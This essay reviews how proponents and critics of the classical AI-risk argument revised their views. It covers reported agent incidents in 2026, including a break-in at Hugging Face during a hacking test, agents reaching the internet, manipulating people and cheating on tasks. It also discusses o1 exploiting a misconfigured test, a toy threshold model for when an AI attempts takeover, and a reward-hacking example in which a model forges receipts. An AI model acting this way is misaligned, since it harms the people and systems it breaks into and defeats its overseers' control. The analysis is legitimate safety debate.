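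$$\text{believer: } \frac{70}{30}\times\frac{50}{80}\times\frac{60}{15} \approx 5.8 \qquad\qquad \text{sceptic: } \frac{30}{70}\times\frac{5}{80}\times\frac{60}{40} \approx 0.04$$

After the same two events, the believer's confidence rises to 85 percent and the sceptic's falls to 4, though neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They disagree about what each view had predicted, and they can only settle that by checking the texts, including the texts behind the figures they give the rival view. Barak and Edelman expected AI to become very good at hacking, but they also hoped that people aided by short-term AI could keep systems secure. A break-in by a company's own agents during a test fits poorly with that hope. It is much less of a problem for Amodei, who had written six months earlier that some odd behaviours would be persistent and destructive.

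### Whether the view still forbids anything

A view that is compatible with both polite chatbots and misbehaving agents may not predict anything. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made this charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* against the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published that year. The first author is again Matthew Barnett, and all three work at Mechanize, an AI start-up, so they have a stake in the answer. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about earlier systems, rather than a hostile superintelligence as proof, and they say that Yudkowsky and Soares have responded to each surprise by arguing that their theory had always been compatible with it.

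Yudkowsky and Soares had offered six pieces of evidence that AIs develop alien drives, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on code by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the antisemitic outbursts of xAI's Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all of these things, so the list fits a theory of humanlike drives better. They also object to the idea that we can learn little from a model's friendliness because it was trained to be friendly. A colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. That trust is reasonable for an ordinary colleague, but less so for one who has learned from millions of trials that bringing cookies gets rewarded.

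A common defence is that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. One defender gave the example of a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is $2^{-60}$, or about one in a billion billion. The physics is sound, but physicists know the half-life because they have watched many such atoms decay, and nobody has watched a superintelligence. Another commenter raised a similar objection, that an astronomer who says an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it should appear next month.

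A forecaster sympathetic to MIRI argued that the charge applies to both sides. If the pessimists and their rivals make the same predictions until it is too late, neither can claim support from the quiet years. He thought MIRI better than most commentators at making specific predictions, though not the best. But the six pieces of evidence undercut his defence, because they can support the classical view only if their absence would have counted against it. On the believer's figures above, a break-in like the Hugging Face incident counts 4 to 1 for the view, and a period without one would have counted $85/40$, or about 2 to 1, against it.

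Some holders of the classical view have made testable predictions. In the thread *veedrac's shortform*, one commenter expected to see instrumental convergence as soon as developers deployed "even semi-competent" agents based on language models. The 2026 incidents support this only in part. Agents have used unauthorised means, but the published cases come largely from tests, even though people have deployed a great many agents. The commenter gave no rate, so it is hard to say how common the behaviour must be for the prediction to be correct.

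Vojta Kovarik, replying to Barnett in 2023, thought the models of the time cared about people's preferences, but not robustly. He said he would change his mind if developers could make a model that users can't trick into breaking its rules, without separate filters on its inputs and outputs. This is a clear test, but it is about robustness and wouldn't settle whether hard tasks require goals. A third commenter held that the idea of a system that can automate all research but can't reason about consequences is incoherent. Such a system would refute him, but one that reasons about consequences and behaves well would not, because he said nothing there about danger.

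Other statements are harder to refute. One commenter, defending the idea that a theory can be unfalsifiable, listed predictions implicit in a 2007 MIRI post, including that an AI can make money without a body and can prove the Riemann hypothesis. The commenter thought they had aged very well but had been unfalsifiable, because a claim that some AI can do something isn't refuted by any number of AIs that can't. In the argument over Amodei's essay, a critic of his wrote that an AI without some tendency to seek power won't be powerful enough for what people want from it. A sufficiently powerful AI without that tendency would refute this claim. But he added that if someone did build one, somebody else could easily build a stronger AI that had the tendency. The addition may be true, but it makes his position much harder to refute, because he could still expect the next AI to be dangerous even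 if the first was harmless.

A defender of Amodei answered this critic by imagining two programmers. The first asks which actions would make the software most likely to get written, and notices that taking over the world is one of them. The second has learned to do the things that produce good code. It can follow the argument for taking over the world but isn't persuaded, as most people wouldn't be. If the most capable agents turn out to be of the second kind, and stay that way while they run long projects among suppliers, rivals and regulators, the classical view will have failed in the kind of case it was meant to cover. To dispute that, its defenders would need to have explained beforehand why such projects were too easy to test it.

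## How proponents of the classical view revised or restated it

Yudkowsky, Soares and their allies have each explained, sometimes more than once, why mild language models do not refute their argument. They gave some of these explanations before the models existed, and others only after the models had surprised them.

### Yudkowsky from 2021 to GPT-4

In September 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo that sufficiently superhuman AI would very likely take over the world, with a partial exception for theorem provers, and he doubted that bigger networks alone would reach that level. In April 2022, in what was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky's later book, opens with that post. On 5 June 2022, Yudkowsky gave his reasons in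 *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of more than 40 numbered points.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky assumed that his readers already accepted orthogonality and instrumental convergence, so he spent little of the list on whether hard problems need goal-directed machines. Most of it concerns why people would fail to control such machines. He says that none of the difficulties is impossible for human science given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but that people have to succeed on the first critical try.

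Yudkowsky thinks alignment may have solutions as simple as replacing the sigmoid with the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, in neural networks, but that nobody will know them in time. Early networks used the sigmoid to squash each unit's signal into a fixed range. Training passes an error signal back through the layers, and each sigmoid multiplies it by at most 1/4. After 20 layers, at most $(1/4)^{20}$ of the signal remains, about one part in a trillion, unless large weights make up for the loss. ReLU avoids this problem by passing positive signals through unchanged, but researchers took decades to adopt it.

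In the list, Yudkowsky presented the classical claim mainly as a claim about pivotal acts. He held that no AI weak enough to be safe by default could do anything that would stop other people from building a dangerous one. A single workable example would refute this. The mathematics of 2026 is not such an example, because none of its theorems stops anyone from building AI.

Five months before ChatGPT's release, he also argued that it would be hard, and probably impossible, to make a powerful system entirely by training it to imitate human words, since words show only the surface of human thinking. He made an exception for a system powerful enough to contain something that was figuring people out, but he thought such a system would no longer be imitating them. Developers later added a great deal of reinforcement learning to their strongest systems, which is consistent with his claim. But pretraining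 alone went further than his remarks in 2021 had suggested it would.

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to, and that the next model worried him. The evidence had changed his view of how far the method would go, but he considered the danger at least as great as before. I think he should have lowered his estimate of the danger at least a little, because GPT-4 showed little sign of wanting anything, whereas his account of deep patterns had led readers to expect that wanting would arrive together with greater capability.

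### Predicting people and being one

A month after GPT-4 came out, Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued against the view that a model trained on human text would stop at human ability. He asked readers to imagine predicting the next word of everything on the internet, which he said probably includes a list where each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it.

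The size of the gap is easy to work out. There are about $1.3 \times 10^{297}$ primes with 300 digits. A predictor that can't factor must spread its bets over nearly all of them, so the first prime on a line costs it roughly

$$\log_2\left(1.3 \times 10^{297}\right) \approx 987 \text{ bits}$$

of surprise, while one that can factor pays a single bit, for guessing which of the two primes comes first. Nobody expects a language model to factor numbers of that size. The example shows only that predicting a writer can require more intelligence than the writer used. The same is true of the results section of a scientific paper, where the author reported what happened and the predictor has to foresee it.

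In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky argued that the training task has no ceiling at human level. He also argued that because the task is different from being human, and harder, it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do. One reader accepted the first conclusion but disputed the second, reasoning that brains also learn partly by predicting what they will see and hear, and that predicting this perfectly is also harder than being a person. The reader concluded that a task's difficulty is weak evidence of how a limited system trained on it will think.

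The first conclusion looks right, although systems that outperformed specialists in 2026 had been trained on more than prediction, so they are not a clean test of it. Yudkowsky had stated the second before GPT-4, writing in 2022 that AI is alien on a staggering scale. Amodei later took the opposite view, that models pick up humanlike personas from text.

Neither conclusion restores the link between ability and goals. A predictor that could factor enormous numbers would have no reason to seek more computers unless something in its training had favoured this. The 2023 post explains how a text model could become very capable, but someone could accept all of it and still expect that model to have no goals.

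### Training for success, in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares supplied the missing step in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. Its main claim is that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die (phrase quoted in context in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*).

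The restated argument begins from the behaviourist sense of wanting that Soares used in 2023. On this account, training on a wide range of hard problems strengthens whatever led to a solution. Some of that is knowledge of particular subjects, but some is useful everywhere, such as checking whether a step worked, trying another route, and treating obstacles as things to overcome. Training can therefore produce persistence without anyone asking for it, because persistent behaviour often succeeds.

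Yudkowsky and Soares's chief example is the test in which o1 exploited a misconfigured environment. The server it was supposed to break into had failed to start, so the model started a new copy with a command that printed the secret. Nobody had trained it to do this. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret the behavior as a general habit of not stopping at obstacles, which the model learned on other problems.

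The other half of the account explains why the system would pursue the wrong target. Natural selection favoured people who liked energy-rich food, and people later invented ice cream and then sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew that ancestral humans sought calories might still not have predicted sucralose. The book says developers will likewise get a system that wants strange things related to what they rewarded.

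In Soares's 2017 talk, a broom caused a flood because somebody had written its objective badly. In the 2025 version of the argument, nobody writes the objective at all. This is a substantial revision, since it gives up the picture of an AI that takes a request too literally. The idea behind it is older, though. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" described how evolution's products don't pursue evolution's target, and he applied the point to neural networks in 2022.

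In The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, a philosophical critic alleges another kind of retreat, saying that the people most alarmed about AI used to predict malign intentions and now insist that it doesn't matter whether machines have intentions. The critic cites Yudkowsky and Soares, who call the question of whether Stockfish wants to win a matter "between you and your dictionary". The dates don't support the charge, since Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI need neither love nor hate you to use your atoms for something else, and Bostrom was already avoiding the word "drive" in 2012. The critic also says that whether an AI is conscious affects what it will do. It might, but the argument from training for success would apply equally to an unconscious system.

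The book's claim about superintelligence is untested because nobody has built one, but its account of wanting can be tested on weaker models. If training for success produces persistence as a general habit, models with more of that training should more often use means nobody approved, including on tasks unlike those they trained on. The prediction was published ten months before the Hugging Face break-in, but after o1 and the chess models that cheated, so part of it describes behavior the authors had already seen.

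### Carlsmith's reply to the book

Joe Carlsmith was well placed to criticise the book, because he had written one of the most careful defences of the worry about power-seeking AI, in 2021, and the report on scheming whose counting argument Belrose and Pope attacked. He published his review on 12 November 2025, shortly after announcing that he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. According to his forum profile, he works there on Claude's values, so he has a stake in the conclusion.

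Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* responds to the book's argument that training will give AI alien motives and that these will be fatal. He thinks the concern has force. His core reply is that people need only AI that does useful work and turns down the chance to take control, not AI whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue as hard as it could. If they needed the second kind, even small flaws would matter, and humanlike motives would be dangerous too. He finds the argument especially weak for AI of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help with the later and harder stages of safety research.

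Some invented numbers show where the two sides part. Suppose an AI puts a value of $V_T$ on the world after a successful takeover, $V_F$ on a failed one and $V_N$ on carrying on with its work. Let $p$ be its chance of success and $c$ its dislike of taking over as such, whatever the result. It tries only if

$$p\,V_T + (1-p)\,V_F - c > V_N, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{V_N + c - V_F}{V_T - V_F}$$

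With $V_T = 100$, $V_F = 0$, $V_N = 60$ and $c = 10$, the AI tries when its chance of success is above 70 percent. If ordinary work gives it 95 instead of 60, the threshold rises to 105 percent, so it never tries. The AI's values need not be human for this to hold. It might care about something bizarre and still get most of what it values by cooperating.

Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute each number. They would say that $p$ is close to 1 for a superintelligence, and that if its strange goals have no limit, $V_T$ is far above anything people would let it have. The dislike $c$ is the kind of constraint that Barnett and Gillen expect to be too shallow. If $c$ falls to zero in the second case, the threshold drops to 95 percent, and an AI that puts its chance of success at 99 percent will try.

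Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest for the next AI systems and most doubtful for the kind named in the book's title. Carlsmith and the book could both be right if AI of intermediate ability stays cooperative long enough to help make the later kind safe. Yudkowsky rejected that plan in 2022 because he thought any AI able to help enough would already be dangerous. The mathematics that AI did under supervision in 2026 somewhat supports Carlsmith on this point.

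### Byrnes and the source of mildness

Steven Byrnes applied the classical argument to a different kind of AI. As early as March 2021, he described the AI he feared as one that learns a model of the world, plans with it and gets its motives from reinforcement learning, much as he thinks the brain does. He contrasts this "brain-like" AI with language models, which he expects it to replace.

Byrnes gave his reasons in two essays posted on 23 June 2025, about four weeks before the olympiad gold. In the second, *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he accepts that Claude seems basically nice and that this counts for something. But he expects the next kind of AI to scheme and to be "not even 'slightly nice'" unless somebody makes a conceptual breakthrough. Researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent or less strike him as bizarrely optimistic.

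Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that most of a language model's competence comes from imitation, which he calls a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour. If a model learns in pretraining that a person would write a certain word next, it writes that word when it runs. Brains don't work like this. Someone at a tennis match may know exactly where the ball will land, but knowing this doesn't make them hit it. In his account, people and brain-like AI do competent things only because doing them, or something like them, was rewarding.

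The two kinds of training have similar formulas. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to output $a$ in situation $s$. Then

$$\text{imitation: } \Delta\theta \propto \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{person}} \mid s) \qquad \text{reinforcement: } \Delta\theta \propto R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{\text{model}} \mid s)$$

where $R$ is the reward. Imitation makes an output more likely because a person produced it. Reinforcement makes an output more likely because it scored well, even if no decent person would have produced it. A clerk who can't find a missing receipt usually says so. Imitating clerks teaches a model to say so, while rewarding it for complete files may teach it to forge one.

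Today's models are trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the question for Byrnes is how much reinforcement it takes to undermine what they learned by imitation. Liron Shapira, a podcaster who campaigns about AI risk, asked him about this in early 2026, after being surprised that Claude Code was so capable yet still friendly. The *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* covers the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks adds a "thin layer" of consequentialism to a model built mostly by imitation. Shapira's accompanying notes, in *AI genius returns to warn of ruthless*, say that the next generation won't be as friendly as Claude seems. All this was public by April 2026, before the summer's incidents.

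A thin layer can still change behaviour a lot. If developers maximise reward while penalising departures from the original model, the final probabilities are

$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{R(a)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the imitating model and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the imitator would forge the receipt once in a million attempts, and forging earns one more point than being honest. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of forging by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and the model forges 2 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is $e^{20}$, and it forges 99.8 percent of the time. A modest change in training takes the model from nearly always honest to nearly always dishonest on this task, while leaving its behaviour alone wherever reward doesn't favour cheating.

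Events in the summer of 2026 came close to that pattern, with ruthless behaviour in hacking tests and none reported in mathematics. This supports Byrnes's explanation of AI's mildness more than his forecast that AI would stay mild until a new design appeared. He had also expected language models to fall short of the most powerful AI. Their proofs of famous conjectures make that harder to believe than it was in June 2025, though they don't refute it.

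Byrnes thinks alignment is far harder than most language model researchers suppose, but somewhat easier than Yudkowsky does. They differ partly over whether a powerful AI's preferences must all be about future outcomes. Byrnes thinks they could include others, such as a preference for acting honestly now. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 2* objected that this oversimplified the view of Yudkowsky, who had never said that every preference must be about outcomes. The commenter preferred to argue that when a mind with both kinds of preference reflects on itself, the part that cares about outcomes can plan to get rid of the other part, which makes no plans. This argument is a reason to expect Carlsmith's $c$ to shrink as AI gets smarter, but nobody has evidence either way.

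### Bostrom and Russell

Bostrom's case from 2012 and 2014 needed less revision than the others because he had attached more conditions to it. His more recent work addresses different questions. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he assumes that people solve the problem of controlling AI and asks what they would do with themselves afterwards. In a working paper from early 2026, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something without it. There he takes the risk for granted and considers how much of it to accept, without revising the instrumental convergence thesis.

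In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell blamed the risks of AI on what he called the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective regardless of the consequences. His remedy was a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and therefore has a reason to let them switch it off. Nobody gives a language model a fixed objective about the world, but in talks in 2023 Russell proposed a new way for one to acquire goals. He said that people write in order to get things, so a model trained to imitate their writing may acquire similar goals, such as persuading others or staying alive. He also said that when he asked Sébastien Bubeck, who had led a Microsoft study of GPT-4, whether the model had goals of its own, Bubeck answered that nobody had any idea.

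Under the scoring rule, this counts as a new claim, dated to 2023. It also conflicts with Byrnes's claim, because Russell attributes the danger to imitation of humans, while Byrnes attributes the models' mildness to it. Both could be partly right, since people write both kind and ruthless things. But the two accounts predict different effects from reinforcement learning. If Russell is right, a model fresh from pretraining should already pursue some human goals when someone connects it to tools. If Byrnes is right, such a model's behaviour should mostly vary with its prompt, and steady pursuit of goals should appear as reward-based training increases. The evidence from OpenAI's agents favours Byrnes, because they had an interest in how their test was scored, which is unusual for a human writer but expected of a system trained on scores.

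### Ngo and Karnofsky

Ngo has had to retract the least. His 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles* split agency into six traits that a system could have to different degrees: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A theorem prover, for example, can fairly be described as high on planning and low on scale, because it plans well about small things. His 2022 paper with Chan and Mindermann linked agency to long, open-ended tasks, and its March 2025 revision added evidence from o1 and Claude.

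Ngo has changed his mind more about theory. In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (March 2025), he argued that a single utility function is the wrong model of an agent and proposed treating agents as coalitions of smaller ones. This removes a premise of Omohundro's case for the drives, but the danger remains because coalitions such as companies and states also seek resources. Ngo's idea was then a research programme, and he made no forecast about particular models.

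Karnofsky changed his position the most, moving towards the classical view. After defending tool AI in 2012, he announced in 2016 that he had changed his mind about the importance of risks from advanced AI. His essay "Why Would AI 'Aim' to Defeat Humanity?", published in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, argued that developers who train AI by trial and error will give it aims they didn't intend. He meant "aim" only in the sense that a chess program aims at checkmate. For example, the people judging an AI's behavior make mistakes, so training will sometimes reward it for telling people what they want to hear, and it may learn to aim at that.

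Karnofsky limited his claim to developers who use methods like those of the time and take no special precautions, and to AI that could defeat everyone if it tried. He has since joined Anthropic, which says it does take precautions. The chat models released days after his essay looked much more like the tools he described in 2012 than the goal-directed AI he described in 2022. The July 2026 agents looked more like the goal-directed AI. His two positions together roughly imply that tools would come first and agents later, but he never stated that as a prediction, so he can't take credit for it.

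### After the summer of 2026

Proponents of the classical view had little to explain after the olympiad gold in July 2025, since Yudkowsky had won his bet on it. They had more to explain after the incidents a year later.

On 16 September 2026, the first anniversary of the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reviewed the past year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They write that in May agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. Larger waves of online activity followed in June, and the agents hacked other companies in July. In a similar case at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. They also report that the swarms cooperated to cheat on tasks, gathered resources and internet access, and looked into their own mortality, and that some chose leaders and some sacrificed themselves for others.

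Resources and survival are obvious items on Omohundro's list, but the self-sacrifice doesn't fit a simple survival instinct. It fits the argument itself well enough, because survival there is only a means to a goal, and one of 1,200 agents that share a goal loses little by stopping if the others carry on. However, the description comes from people with an obvious stake, and METR inferred a narrower motive, an interest in the test's scorer.

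Supporters made the strongest claims of vindication. Shapira (2026), in *OpenAI's BOMBSHELL Hack*, said that the failures Yudkowsky had predicted years ago were happening in production. Scott Alexander argued this more carefully in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. Critics had said that language models made the paperclip story obsolete because they only predict text. Alexander replied that the models' mildness had been temporary. He pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario he had helped write in April 2025, which said that companies would follow pretraining with training on coding, hacking and similar tasks, and that this would give models goals based on succeeding at tasks. He called the break-in a "textbook-perfect example".

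That prediction came before the events, and it is more specific than the book's. Alexander also listed the facts that weaken the case. The agents were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards, and the test environment may have been badly built. He thought the main point still held, because the paperclip machine was also only doing what it had been told to do.

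In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, interpreted the same facts in the opposite way. He took small comfort that the system was following instructions and only trying to cheat on a test, and had not built a goal for itself. He still called for the industry to slow down or pause.

Marcus's distinction doesn't count against Bostrom, whose machine does harm by carrying out a goal its makers gave it. It counts somewhat against the 2025 book, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to develop alien goals that nobody asked for. If the agents only wanted a high score on the test in front of them, Bostrom's account of a request without proper limits describes them better. If they cared about scorers in general, which METR's findings don't rule out, Yudkowsky and Soares's account describes them better. Giving the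 same agents an unrelated task with a visible scorer and no reason to hack it would help to decide between the two.

Soares has since made a forecast with a deadline. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported on 27 October that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than 10 years left at better than even. Survival to October 2036 would be only weak evidence against his forecast, since someone who gave survival a 99 percent chance would have assigned it about twice the probability he did, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to record the result.
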